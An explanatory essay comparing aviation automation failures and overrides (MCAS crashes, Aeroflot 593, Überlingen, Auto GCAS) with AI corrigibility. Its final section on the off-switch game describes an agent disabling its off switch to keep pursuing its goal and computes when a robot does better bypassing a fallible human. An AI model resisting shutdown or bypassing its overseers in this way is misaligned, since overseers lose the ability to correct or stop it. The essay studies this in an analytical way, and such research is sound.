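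Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped the nose-down movement and reversed it for as long as the pilot held them. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to a balanced aircraft each time. If a pilot trimmed only part of the way back, MCAS still reset, and its next command began with the aircraft already trimmed too far nose-down. A pilot could also, by KNKT's account, have prevented further activations by not touching the trim switches, since MCAS would then not have reset, though no pilot could have been expected to guess this.

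Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off nose-down electric trim, but MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, point out that this made the aircraft seem unpredictable. Pulling back stopped nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS. A pilot who did not know which function was moving the stabilizer could not know whether pulling back would stop it.

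The reliable veto was a pair of cutout switches behind the thrust levers. Moving either one cut power to the trim motor, which stopped MCAS but also took away the pilots' own electric trim. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew who flew it to Jakarta that night had the same trouble as the crew who died the next morning. They used the cutout switches after 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds, then landed safely using the hand wheel. In the log, the captain recorded only disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, not the runaway trim or the use of the switches. The switches were back in their normal position when the next crew took over.

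Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 a.m. local time. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, activated and stayed on for most of the flight. When the flaps came fully up, automatic trim pushed the stabilizer nose-down for about 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Barshi and colleagues note that if the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would have stayed off and the flight could have landed safely. The flaps came up again about three minutes later, without any discussion on the voice recorder.

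From 6:25:27, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. The captain countered with nose-up trim, usually for three to seven seconds, and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. The first officer was finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the captain never told him about the trimming. Barshi and colleagues suggest that the captain may not have been fully aware of it.

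At 6:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take control. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, MCAS activated five more times and trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in all, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10 seconds. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units on the cockpit trim scale to 0.3, where zero is fully nose-down. The first officer was pulling with up to 103 pounds of force, and the certification rules allow 75 pounds for a brief two-handed pull. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots after the flaps came up for the last time.

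The runaway stabilizer procedure would have led the pilots to the cutout switches, but KNKT thought this fault did not look like a typical runaway. The stabilizer stopped when the pilots trimmed and stayed still for several seconds afterward, rather than moving continuously. The noise of the stick shaker may also have covered the sound of the trim wheels turning.

### Ethiopian 302

On the second flight, the crew did find the switches. In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's was about 15. The autopilot engaged on the crew's third attempt and flew the aircraft for 32 seconds before disconnecting itself. MCAS activated four seconds later, as the flaps reached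 the up position.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS command | What the crew did | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | Nose-down for 9 seconds | The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.1 units, then 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Nose-down for about 7 seconds | The captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, which cut the command short | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | Nose-down, with no effect | The crew had moved the cutout switches about 5 seconds earlier | 2.3 units |
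| 05:43:21 | Nose-down for about 5 seconds | The crew had restored power to the trim motor and were pulling on the column | 1.0 unit |

The pilots cut the power about 38 seconds after the first activation, much sooner than the Lion Air crew of the night before. But by then the stabilizer had moved from its takeoff setting of 5.6 units to 2.3. For the next two and a half minutes, they pulled on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and at such speeds air loads can make the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it was not working.

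At 05:43:04, the captain said the pitch was not enough, and then, "Put them up." The voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches going back on. The crew tried to engage the autopilot, which cannot engage while the switches are in cutout, and made two short nose-up trim inputs. MCAS activated about five seconds after the second input. The recorders stopped 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40 degrees down.

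As at Nagoya, the veto stopped the stabilizer but left it where it was. To recover, the crew also had to move it back, and the only powered way to do that was with the motor that MCAS could use.

Investigators disagreed over other parts of the Ethiopian report. The NTSB, the US safety board, found that the sensor had failed because something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane, and said the EAIB had left out evidence for this. It also called the EAIB's criticism of the missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that French investigators also criticized the Ethiopian report, and describes the dispute as a rare split among the authorities in an accident investigation.

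### The argument that MCAS was incorrigible

One online version of the corrigibility argument treats MCAS as a specialized AI, though this is admittedly a stretch. MCAS did a job that normally belongs to a pilot, pushing the nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too high. The argument contrasts it with a car's cruise control, which a driver can switch off by braking or override for as long as they like by accelerating. When a pilot raised the nose on the MAX, MCAS only paused before pushing it down again. On this view, MCAS disregarded critical human input and worked against its operators to reach its goal, whereas a corrigible agent would have helped them.

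Its author conceded that the definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues concerns programmers, not pilots, and that MCAS would probably not have resisted a software update. But many systems check remote updates before installing them. The author argued that if such a check examined the new code's behavior and rejected whatever did not meet the old code's standards, the system would be locking out its programmers too, and the corrigibility failure would be complete.

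The argument is also wrong about the mechanism. In it, pilots stop MCAS by disconnecting the autopilot, but MCAS worked only when the autopilot was already off. On Flight 302, the autopilot's disconnection was one of the conditions that let MCAS start. MCAS did not simply override the pilots, because they could always interrupt it for a few seconds with the electric trim switches and could stop it completely with the cutout switches.

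### Does the label fit?

The main objection is that a function with fixed logic cannot be incorrigible in the sense that worries alignment researchers. MCAS had no model of the pilots and no score that would fall if they stopped it, so it opposed them without resisting them, in the terms used for the Nagoya autopilot. The third activation on Flight 302 is good evidence of this. The computer sent a nose-down command to a motor without power, nothing moved, and MCAS took no other action. An agent with a stake in lowering the nose would have had a reason to try another way, or to keep the pilots from using the switches.

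This objection seems right, but the crashes do show that a system can accept every correction a person makes and still defeat that person. The Lion Air captain overrode MCAS about 20 times, and it activated a 21st time as if he had never touched the trim. Each input interrupted MCAS only briefly, and nothing in its logic counted repeated corrections as a sign that its sensor might be wrong. A designer of an AI agent could easily make the same mistake, for example by letting a user cancel an action without changing whatever led the agent to choose it.

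The comparison with corrigibility is less helpful in explaining why the pilots had so much trouble, because it focuses on the machine's goal, and MCAS's goal was not obviously wrong. Lowering the nose is a sensible response to a dangerously high angle of attack. The pilots had trouble because the angle-of-attack reading was false, MCAS had enough authority to make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the Lion Air crew did not know the system existed.

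Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background, that pilots would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that the existing procedure for runaway trim would deal with a failure. KNKT concluded that the omission made it harder for the crews to diagnose the problem. The pilots also lacked a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended the warning to be standard, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had chosen that indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them.

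The safety analysis had gaps as well. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out. They had tested the 0.6-degree movement at high speed in a simulator, but not the 2.5-degree movement at low speed. Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use electric trim until MCAS had finished its first 10-second command. Boeing had rated a false activation as "major", a category below "hazardous", so it did not have to do the more detailed failure analyses that might have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

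Lion Air 610 is probably better described as a failure of observability, but that does not fully explain Ethiopian 302. Barshi and colleagues say that its crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had been reminded of the procedure for disabling it. The crew did disable it, but still could not restore the trim. Knowing about a hidden function is not enough if vetoing it leaves users with a machine they can no longer control.

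MCAS also did not prevent a redesign. Boeing could rewrite it as soon as it decided to, and people caused the delay. Four months after the Lion Air crash, Flight 302 still had MCAS logic that could restart after every correction.

### The redesign

Boeing described three changes to MCAS in its statement on the Lion Air report. The system would turn on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and its total command would always stay small enough for pilots to override with the control column. Boeing also said it was updating the crew manuals and pilot training.

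The first change addresses the sensor failure that began both accidents. The second change, a limit of one activation, prevents the cycle in which the pilot's own trim input re-armed MCAS. The third change may matter most if the others fail, because it gives pilots a way to recover without recognizing MCAS or remembering a switch. The FAA's override rule requires much the same of autopilots.

*Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) describes in more detail how the new version handles the sensors. If the left and right readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS does not activate. If they differ by less, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and the value it last selected. The FAA also required a monitor to stop erroneous trim commands from the flight control computer.

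### Would an arbiter be safer than a fixed priority?

Curran and colleagues think the redesign gives pilots too much authority. In their view, the original MCAS gave fixed priority to the software, the new version gives it to the pilot, and either choice creates a single point of failure because the side with priority may be wrong. They propose a third version, SA-MCAS (for "semi-autonomous"), which determines from the circumstances whether the automatic command should take effect.

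They compared the three versions in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, using replicas of Boeing's designs built from public information and a scripted pilot. One set of tests gave MCAS false readings from one of the two sensors. If *x*(*t*) is the true angle of attack and *x̃*(*t*) is the reading, the three kinds of error are:

$$\tilde{x}(t)=\delta \qquad \tilde{x}(t)=x(t)+\delta \qquad \tilde{x}(t)=x(t_0)+f(t)$$

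The first fault is a sensor stuck at a constant value δ, as on the Ethiopian flight. The second adds a constant offset to the reading, as on the Lion Air flight. In the third, the reading drifts away from its value at time *t*<sub>0</sub>. In another set of tests, the sensors worked but the scripted pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The researchers then searched for the point at which the pilot could no longer recover.

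| What they measured | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset in one sensor that leads to a crash | 13.9° | No failure | No failure |
| Time the pilot has to react to a false activation | 2.8 seconds | No failure | No failure |
| Pitch angle from which the pilot can no longer recover after causing a stall | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |
| Time the pilot has to begin recovery after a stall at 50° of pitch | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

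The redesign removed every failure caused by a single bad sensor, but it gave the pilot about 1.7 seconds less to recover from a stall the pilot had caused. Curran and colleagues attribute the lost time to the redesign's limit of one activation, since the original version would keep pushing the nose down for as long as the stall lasted. They argue that the lost time matters because FAA training material describes reaction times of four seconds as common.

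SA-MCAS gets the best result in each row by checking the sensors more thoroughly. It estimates the angle of attack from other flight data in two ways, one of which uses a model of how the aircraft flies. It keeps only the estimates that agree with each other and discards any sensor reading that is too far from them. If the remaining data show a stall, it trims the nose down, and if no reliable data remain, it does nothing. Curran and colleagues argue that this would also protect against two sensors that are wrong in the same way, which the redesigned MCAS could not detect. But their stress tests put an error in only one sensor.

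Some of their assumptions make the original MCAS look worse than it was. They write that it had absolute authority and that there was no switch to cut it off, but the crews of Ethiopian 302 and the earlier Lion Air flight both used one. Their scripted pilot also corrects the trim with the hand wheel, which takes 18 turns for each degree of stabilizer movement. To undo a full command before the next one arrives 11 seconds later, that pilot would need to turn the wheel at

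$$\frac{18 \times 2.5}{11} \approx 4.1 \text{ turns per second,}$$

which the researchers consider impractical for more than a few seconds. In their tests, the aircraft was lost after the third activation. The Lion Air captain had electric trim and kept the aircraft flying through 21.

The best reply to their case against the redesign is that they judge MCAS by a purpose it did not have. Boeing added it to adjust how the controls felt near a stall, not to rescue an aircraft that a pilot had pulled up to 50 degrees. For comparison, Flight 302 was at about 15 degrees just after takeoff. Removing the failure that destroyed two aircraft seems to justify losing some protection in such an extreme maneuver.

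SA-MCAS also does less arbitration than its description suggests. Its published algorithm uses sensor data but not the pilot's actions, so it can judge whether the software has good enough information to act, but not whether the pilot or the software is right. Boeing could add this useful check and still let pilots override MCAS. Curran and colleagues recommend that pilots be able to disable SA-MCAS if its algorithm goes wrong. They acknowledge that this may seem to contradict their original argument, and it does, because it gives the pilot the final say again.

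## Aeroflot 593, Überlingen and automatic ground avoidance: when the human input is wrong

Giving the pilot the final say is a sensible default, but it assumes that the pilot is competent, is awake and knows whose instructions to follow. Aeroflot Flight 593 crashed after a 15-year-old took the captain's seat. Two airliners collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew received opposite commands from a controller and the plane's collision-avoidance system. Fighter pilots sometimes pass out and crash into the ground.

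### A silent handover on Aeroflot 593

Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia just before 1 a.m. local time on March 23, 1994, killing all 75 people on board. According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), every system and engine worked until the aircraft exceeded its structural limits in the last minutes.

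The relief captain, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, had let his two children take turns in his seat. When his daughter was there, he turned the autopilot's heading knob so that the aircraft banked left and then came back, as if she were flying it. He did the same for his son, Eldar, but also let him turn the control wheel. Eldar turned it a few degrees to the left and held it for three seconds. The autopilot countered with an aileron, a hinged wing surface that banks the aircraft. When Kudrinsky then turned the heading knob left, the autopilot began moving the controls the way Eldar was pushing, and the resistance at the wheel faded.

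About 40 seconds later, the aircraft was in a 15-degree right bank on its way back to course, and the autopilot commanded a shallower bank. Eldar and the copilot, Igor Piskarev, were both holding their wheels slightly to the right. When the combined force reached 11 to 13 kilograms (24 to 29 pounds), a clutch released the motor that moves the ailerons. It is therefore only partly right to say that a child switched off the autopilot.

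The investigators thought Piskarev would certainly have felt the release if he alone had been holding the controls. With two people holding them, he could attribute any change in force to Eldar. He had no other cue, because the A310 had no light or sound to signal the release and the display still showed the mode the crew had selected earlier. The clutch also released at a lower force than the 15 to 17 kilograms given in the manual, and the pilots may not have known how it worked.

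Only the ailerons had switched to manual control, and the autopilot was still holding altitude. The bank increased too slowly for anyone to feel. Eldar noticed it first, at about 20 degrees, and asked why the aircraft was turning. The pilots tried to work out why the autopilot would turn and decided it was flying a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits. Meanwhile the bank passed 45 degrees, the operating limit. An aircraft in a steep bank needs a higher angle of attack to maintain altitude. The autopilot raised the angle, which brought the wings toward a stall, and at just over 50 degrees of bank the aircraft began to shake.

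Kudrinsky shouted to hold the column. He meant that someone should stop the roll, and Piskarev understood and turned his wheel hard to the left. The left wheel stayed almost centered for several seconds, possibly because Eldar took the words literally. The autopilot disconnected completely, with an alarm, about 45 seconds after the clutch had released. By then, the aircraft was almost on its side and diving. The crew pulled out of the dive, but the aircraft stalled again, spun and hit a hillside.

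### Why yielding has to be announced

In an online discussion of corrigibility in existing machines, one commenter cited this crash as an example, saying that the autopilot had "a new feature of 'corrigibility'" and switched off when the boy turned the wheel 15 degrees. The trigger was the force on the wheel rather than its angle, but the comparison is fair up to a point. The A310's autopilot gave way to a steady push on the controls, unlike the A300's at Nagoya, but nobody had meant the push as a correction.

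The discussion also touched on whether Airbus could assume that adequately trained pilots would be flying, or whether safety systems should be foolproof. Kudrinsky had broken the rules by giving up his seat, but the trained pilot at the other controls did not notice the release either.

The case is weak evidence against having automation yield to human input. If an alarm had sounded when the clutch released, Piskarev would have had about 20 seconds before the bank reached 45 degrees. The Russian Ministry of Transport concluded that a signal could have let the crew detect the change in time. It noted that an airworthiness standard and guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, already called for one. It recommended preventing the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning, rather than preventing the release altogether. The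 US rule written after Nagoya also requires a warning.

The autopilot yielded only in part, which may have been as harmful as yielding silently. It handed part of the flying to people who did not know they had it, but kept holding altitude, which took the aircraft toward a stall. The investigators listed this altitude-holding among the causes. An AI agent could fail in a similar way if it dropped one part of a task when interrupted and carried on with the rest, while its user assumed that it had stopped completely or not at all.

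### Opposite commands over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. TCAS first alerts the crew to the other aircraft with a traffic advisory. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilots have to carry out the command themselves.

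Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev Tu-154M | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | No instruction from the controller |
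| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands a climb just as the crew start down | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | The aircraft is starting down |
| 21:35:10 | The crew continue descending | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The crew continue descending | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not notice |
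| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands a faster climb | The crew continue descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that the commands conflicted. A copilot who had no duties on that flight remarked that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot questioned this, but the controller's second call cut the discussion short. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at 10 o'clock, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

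The controller did not know that TCAS had issued commands, because the system did not transmit them to the ground. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his company's management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar display. Once he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he turned his attention to a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. The 757's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the copilot was returning from the lavatory and the frequency was busy. Their message then overlapped with a call from the Airbus.

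The controller gave his instruction too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but it might still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not existed. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the impact, so it would probably have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS instead, the two aircraft would have ended up even further apart. Either plan could have worked if both crews had followed it, but they collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS.

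TCAS could not recover from this either. The version on both aircraft could reverse its commands if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under certain conditions, one of which was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The Tupolev and the 757 were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS kept commanding one to climb and the other to descend. The designers had restricted reversals so that frequent changes would not make pilots lose confidence in the system.

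### Deciding in advance whose command counts

The BFU listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as an immediate cause of the accident, but it also blamed the rules the crew worked under. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's operations manual could have supported either obeying the controller or obeying TCAS. It listed following controllers' instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision and described the response to a TCAS command as a "recommendation", but it also prohibited any maneuver contrary to a TCAS command.

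In its 1997 training objectives, ICAO had already instructed pilots to follow TCAS if a controller gave a conflicting instruction, and ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this in a letter after the accident. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator equipped for TCAS practice. The 757's pilots had practiced their response in a simulator.

ICAO also had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided off Japan and one crew's violent maneuver to avoid the other aircraft injured about 100 people. In a later working paper, ICAO identified the same pattern in an earlier case and at Überlingen. In both, a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS command, and a crew flew opposite to the command.

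ICAO's governing council approved amended procedures for use from 2003. They require pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, to follow it even against a controller's instruction, and never to maneuver in the opposite direction. Pilots may decline to follow an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also gives TCAS priority over controllers. ACAS is the general name for systems of this kind.

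Once a pilot reports a TCAS maneuver, the controller has a matching duty not to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance. That rule predated the Überlingen accident but had no effect there because the controller never took in the report. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically.

There are two arguments for putting TCAS first, and one is about coordination. The crews cannot confer in the seconds available. As ICAO explained, their TCAS commands are designed to complement each other, while a controller may not know about them. The BFU wrote that TCAS only makes sense if crews everywhere comply. But this argument alone would justify any fixed order of priority that everyone knew, including one that put controllers first.

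The other argument, about information, favors TCAS. FlightGlobal, reporting advice to pilots, notes that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Looking outside may not help the pilot either, since the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the command. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they have no better basis for it than TCAS provides.

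A fixed order of priority will sometimes favor the worse command, for instance if a transponder sends a false altitude. The exception for the aircraft's safety gives pilots some room to respond, but little time. Even so, the rule seems clearly better than leaving a crew to settle a question of authority in 36 seconds with a controller talking over them, as happened at Überlingen.

Überlingen suggests that a list of the parties with a claim on an AI agent, like the one in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, needs an order of precedence, and that the lower-ranked parties need to know the order too. If the controller had known that TCAS was directing both aircraft, the rules would have required him to stop giving instructions that could change their paths. Developers could similarly make an agent tell a user when someone with higher priority has already given it a conflicting command.

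### Taking over from a pilot who cannot respond

TCAS depends on a pilot to carry out its commands, so it can't help when the pilot is unconscious. In a hard turn, a fighter pilot can pass out because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists this among the reasons pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, along with disorientation, distraction and fixation on a target. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) counts 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. They account for 75 percent of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

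The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent them. The laboratory developed it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16. It uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control at the last instant. According to the U.S. Air Force, it rolls the aircraft upright and then pulls up at about 5 G, or five times the force of gravity. Control then returns to the pilot. The pilot does not have to start the recovery, but Defence Blog notes that the system has a pilot override.

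The timing suggests that the designers' first priority was to avoid interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive toward the ground on purpose, so a system with a generous safety margin would keep interrupting them, and they might stop using it. Auto GCAS doesn't intervene until there is almost no time left to recover. This should keep nuisance activations rare, because few pilots would deliberately wait any longer to pull up, but it leaves little room for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimated position. Setting the force that disconnects an autopilot involves the same kind of compromise, except that the designers of Auto GCAS can use the time left before impact instead of guessing at the pilot's intentions.

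In a test program that ended in 2010, the U.S. Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. This is good evidence that the maneuver works once it begins, but weaker evidence about unwanted activations in everyday flying, because test crews fly at the ground on purpose. The Air Force began installing the system across its F-16 fleet in 2013, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentions that a test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in service.

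On May 5, 2016, an F-16 pilot lost consciousness, and Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it. By then, the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots. Lockheed Martin put the total at 10 pilots and nine F-16s in May 2020, and it is probably higher now. Neither Weber nor the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) gives a newer count, though the Air Force says the F-16 system is still being expanded and upgraded. These totals show that the system can save pilots, but not how often its decisions are correct, because they leave out crashes it failed to prevent and recoveries that weren't needed.

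### An override that stays open

When Auto GCAS takes over from an unconscious pilot, it does not overrule anyone, because the pilot is not giving commands. A disoriented pilot is a harder case, because they may be steering toward the ground while believing that the aircraft is climbing. The system has to act against the pilot's inputs, at least for a few seconds. But the override still works, so a pilot who is confused enough could use it to stop the recovery.

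Removing the override would close that gap, but the pilot could then no longer stop a pull-up when the map is wrong or another aircraft is in the way. The value of a veto depends partly on how often the person using it is right. Silence and refusal also differ in practice, because Auto GCAS can act without the pilot's consent, but a pilot who is awake can still refuse. That arrangement suits a danger that leaves no time to ask, provided the pilot knows the system is there and can stop it easily.

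MCAS also moved the controls without the pilot's approval, and comparing the two systems shows how much the safety of such automation depends on what its errors do to the aircraft. False MCAS activations pushed the nose toward the ground, but an unnecessary Auto GCAS recovery pulls the aircraft up. This may spoil an attack run and could be dangerous in close formation, but it usually leaves the pilot with more height and more time to take over.

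Weber also describes a companion system that flies the maneuver to avoid other aircraft. Combined with Auto GCAS, it would spare a crew the decision the Tupolev's pilots faced about whether to obey a spoken command. But pilots would also lose the chance to catch a bad command before the aircraft moved, so an override that works during the maneuver becomes more important.

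## The off-switch game and other models of why an agent would resist

Whether a pilot's veto over Auto GCAS does more good than harm depends partly on how often the pilot is right. Alignment researchers have asked a related question, mainly using mathematical models, about when an agent that could disable its own off switch would score better, by its own measure, if it left the switch working. Most of these models deal with shutdown, and only a few deal with a change of goal, which requires more of the machine.

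### Why almost any goal gives a reason to stay on

A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, and which picks whatever action makes delivery most likely, can have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, so disabling the switch scores higher than leaving it alone, as long as doing so barely interferes with the delivery. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning works for most objectives, so researchers call staying switched on an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve other goals.

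Changing a robot's goal can prevent it from achieving the old one, much as shutting it down can. If someone tells the robot to fetch tea instead of coffee, it keeps running, but the coffee still doesn't arrive. Hudson points out that a shutdown can count as a change of goal, and a change of goal as a shutdown followed by replacement with a different agent. But after a shutdown command the machine only has to stop safely, while after a change of goal it has to do the new job well and must not have already used up the resources that job needs.

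The argument assumes an agent that can take its off switch into account and do something about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of a system that can do neither. Whether MuZero stops depends only on what people want, and the same is true of autopilots.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It is trying to maximize that value but doesn't know what it is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

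| Robot's move | Value if the human would allow the action | Value if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 1.2$$

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4.8 over acting is exactly the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information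 never has negative expected value.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-p) \times 10 - 0.4p \times 12 = 6 - 10.8p.$$

At an error rate of 10 percent, the expected value of waiting for the human is still 4.92. It falls to 1.2, the value of acting at once, when the error rate *p* is about 0.44. Above that rate, the robot does better by bypassing the human. The threshold is below one half because the action is worth taking on average, so the human's judgment has to be somewhat better than chance to be worth waiting for.

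A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring. If it assigns probability 1 to the +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10(1 − *p*), which is less than 10 unless the human never errs. The coffee robot is in this position. An agent with a fixed objective might still listen to someone who knows facts it lacks, such as that the café is closed. But it would treat that person only as a source of information, and would have no reason to wait for them once it had the facts.

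### When the robot judges the human

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a human who allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 5 in the example above, the human wrongly stops the good action about 12 percent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 8 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 4.9. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer, Δ, works out as

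$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the human is discerning, and less when it is confident and expects the human to overrule it anyway.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The autopilot of the A310 on Aeroflot 593 had no way to take into account who was overriding it, and it disengaged from the ailerons under a force that came partly from a 15-year-old.

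Giving the machine discretion is also dangerous, because the human's veto then depends on the machine's estimate of both the action and the human. An agent on the 737 MAX that trusted its one faulty angle-of-attack sensor would be confident that the nose should go down, and the off-switch calculation would then favor bypassing the pilots when they were right. The FAA's override rule does not depend on the autopilot's estimate of the pilot's reliability, and that seems better wherever someone competent is usually at the controls.

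Designers cannot fix this by making the robot unsure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot serving customers with varying preferences produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but serve customers worse, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model by letting both players have private information. It shows that giving either player more information can increase or decrease the AI's deference, even under idealized assumptions.

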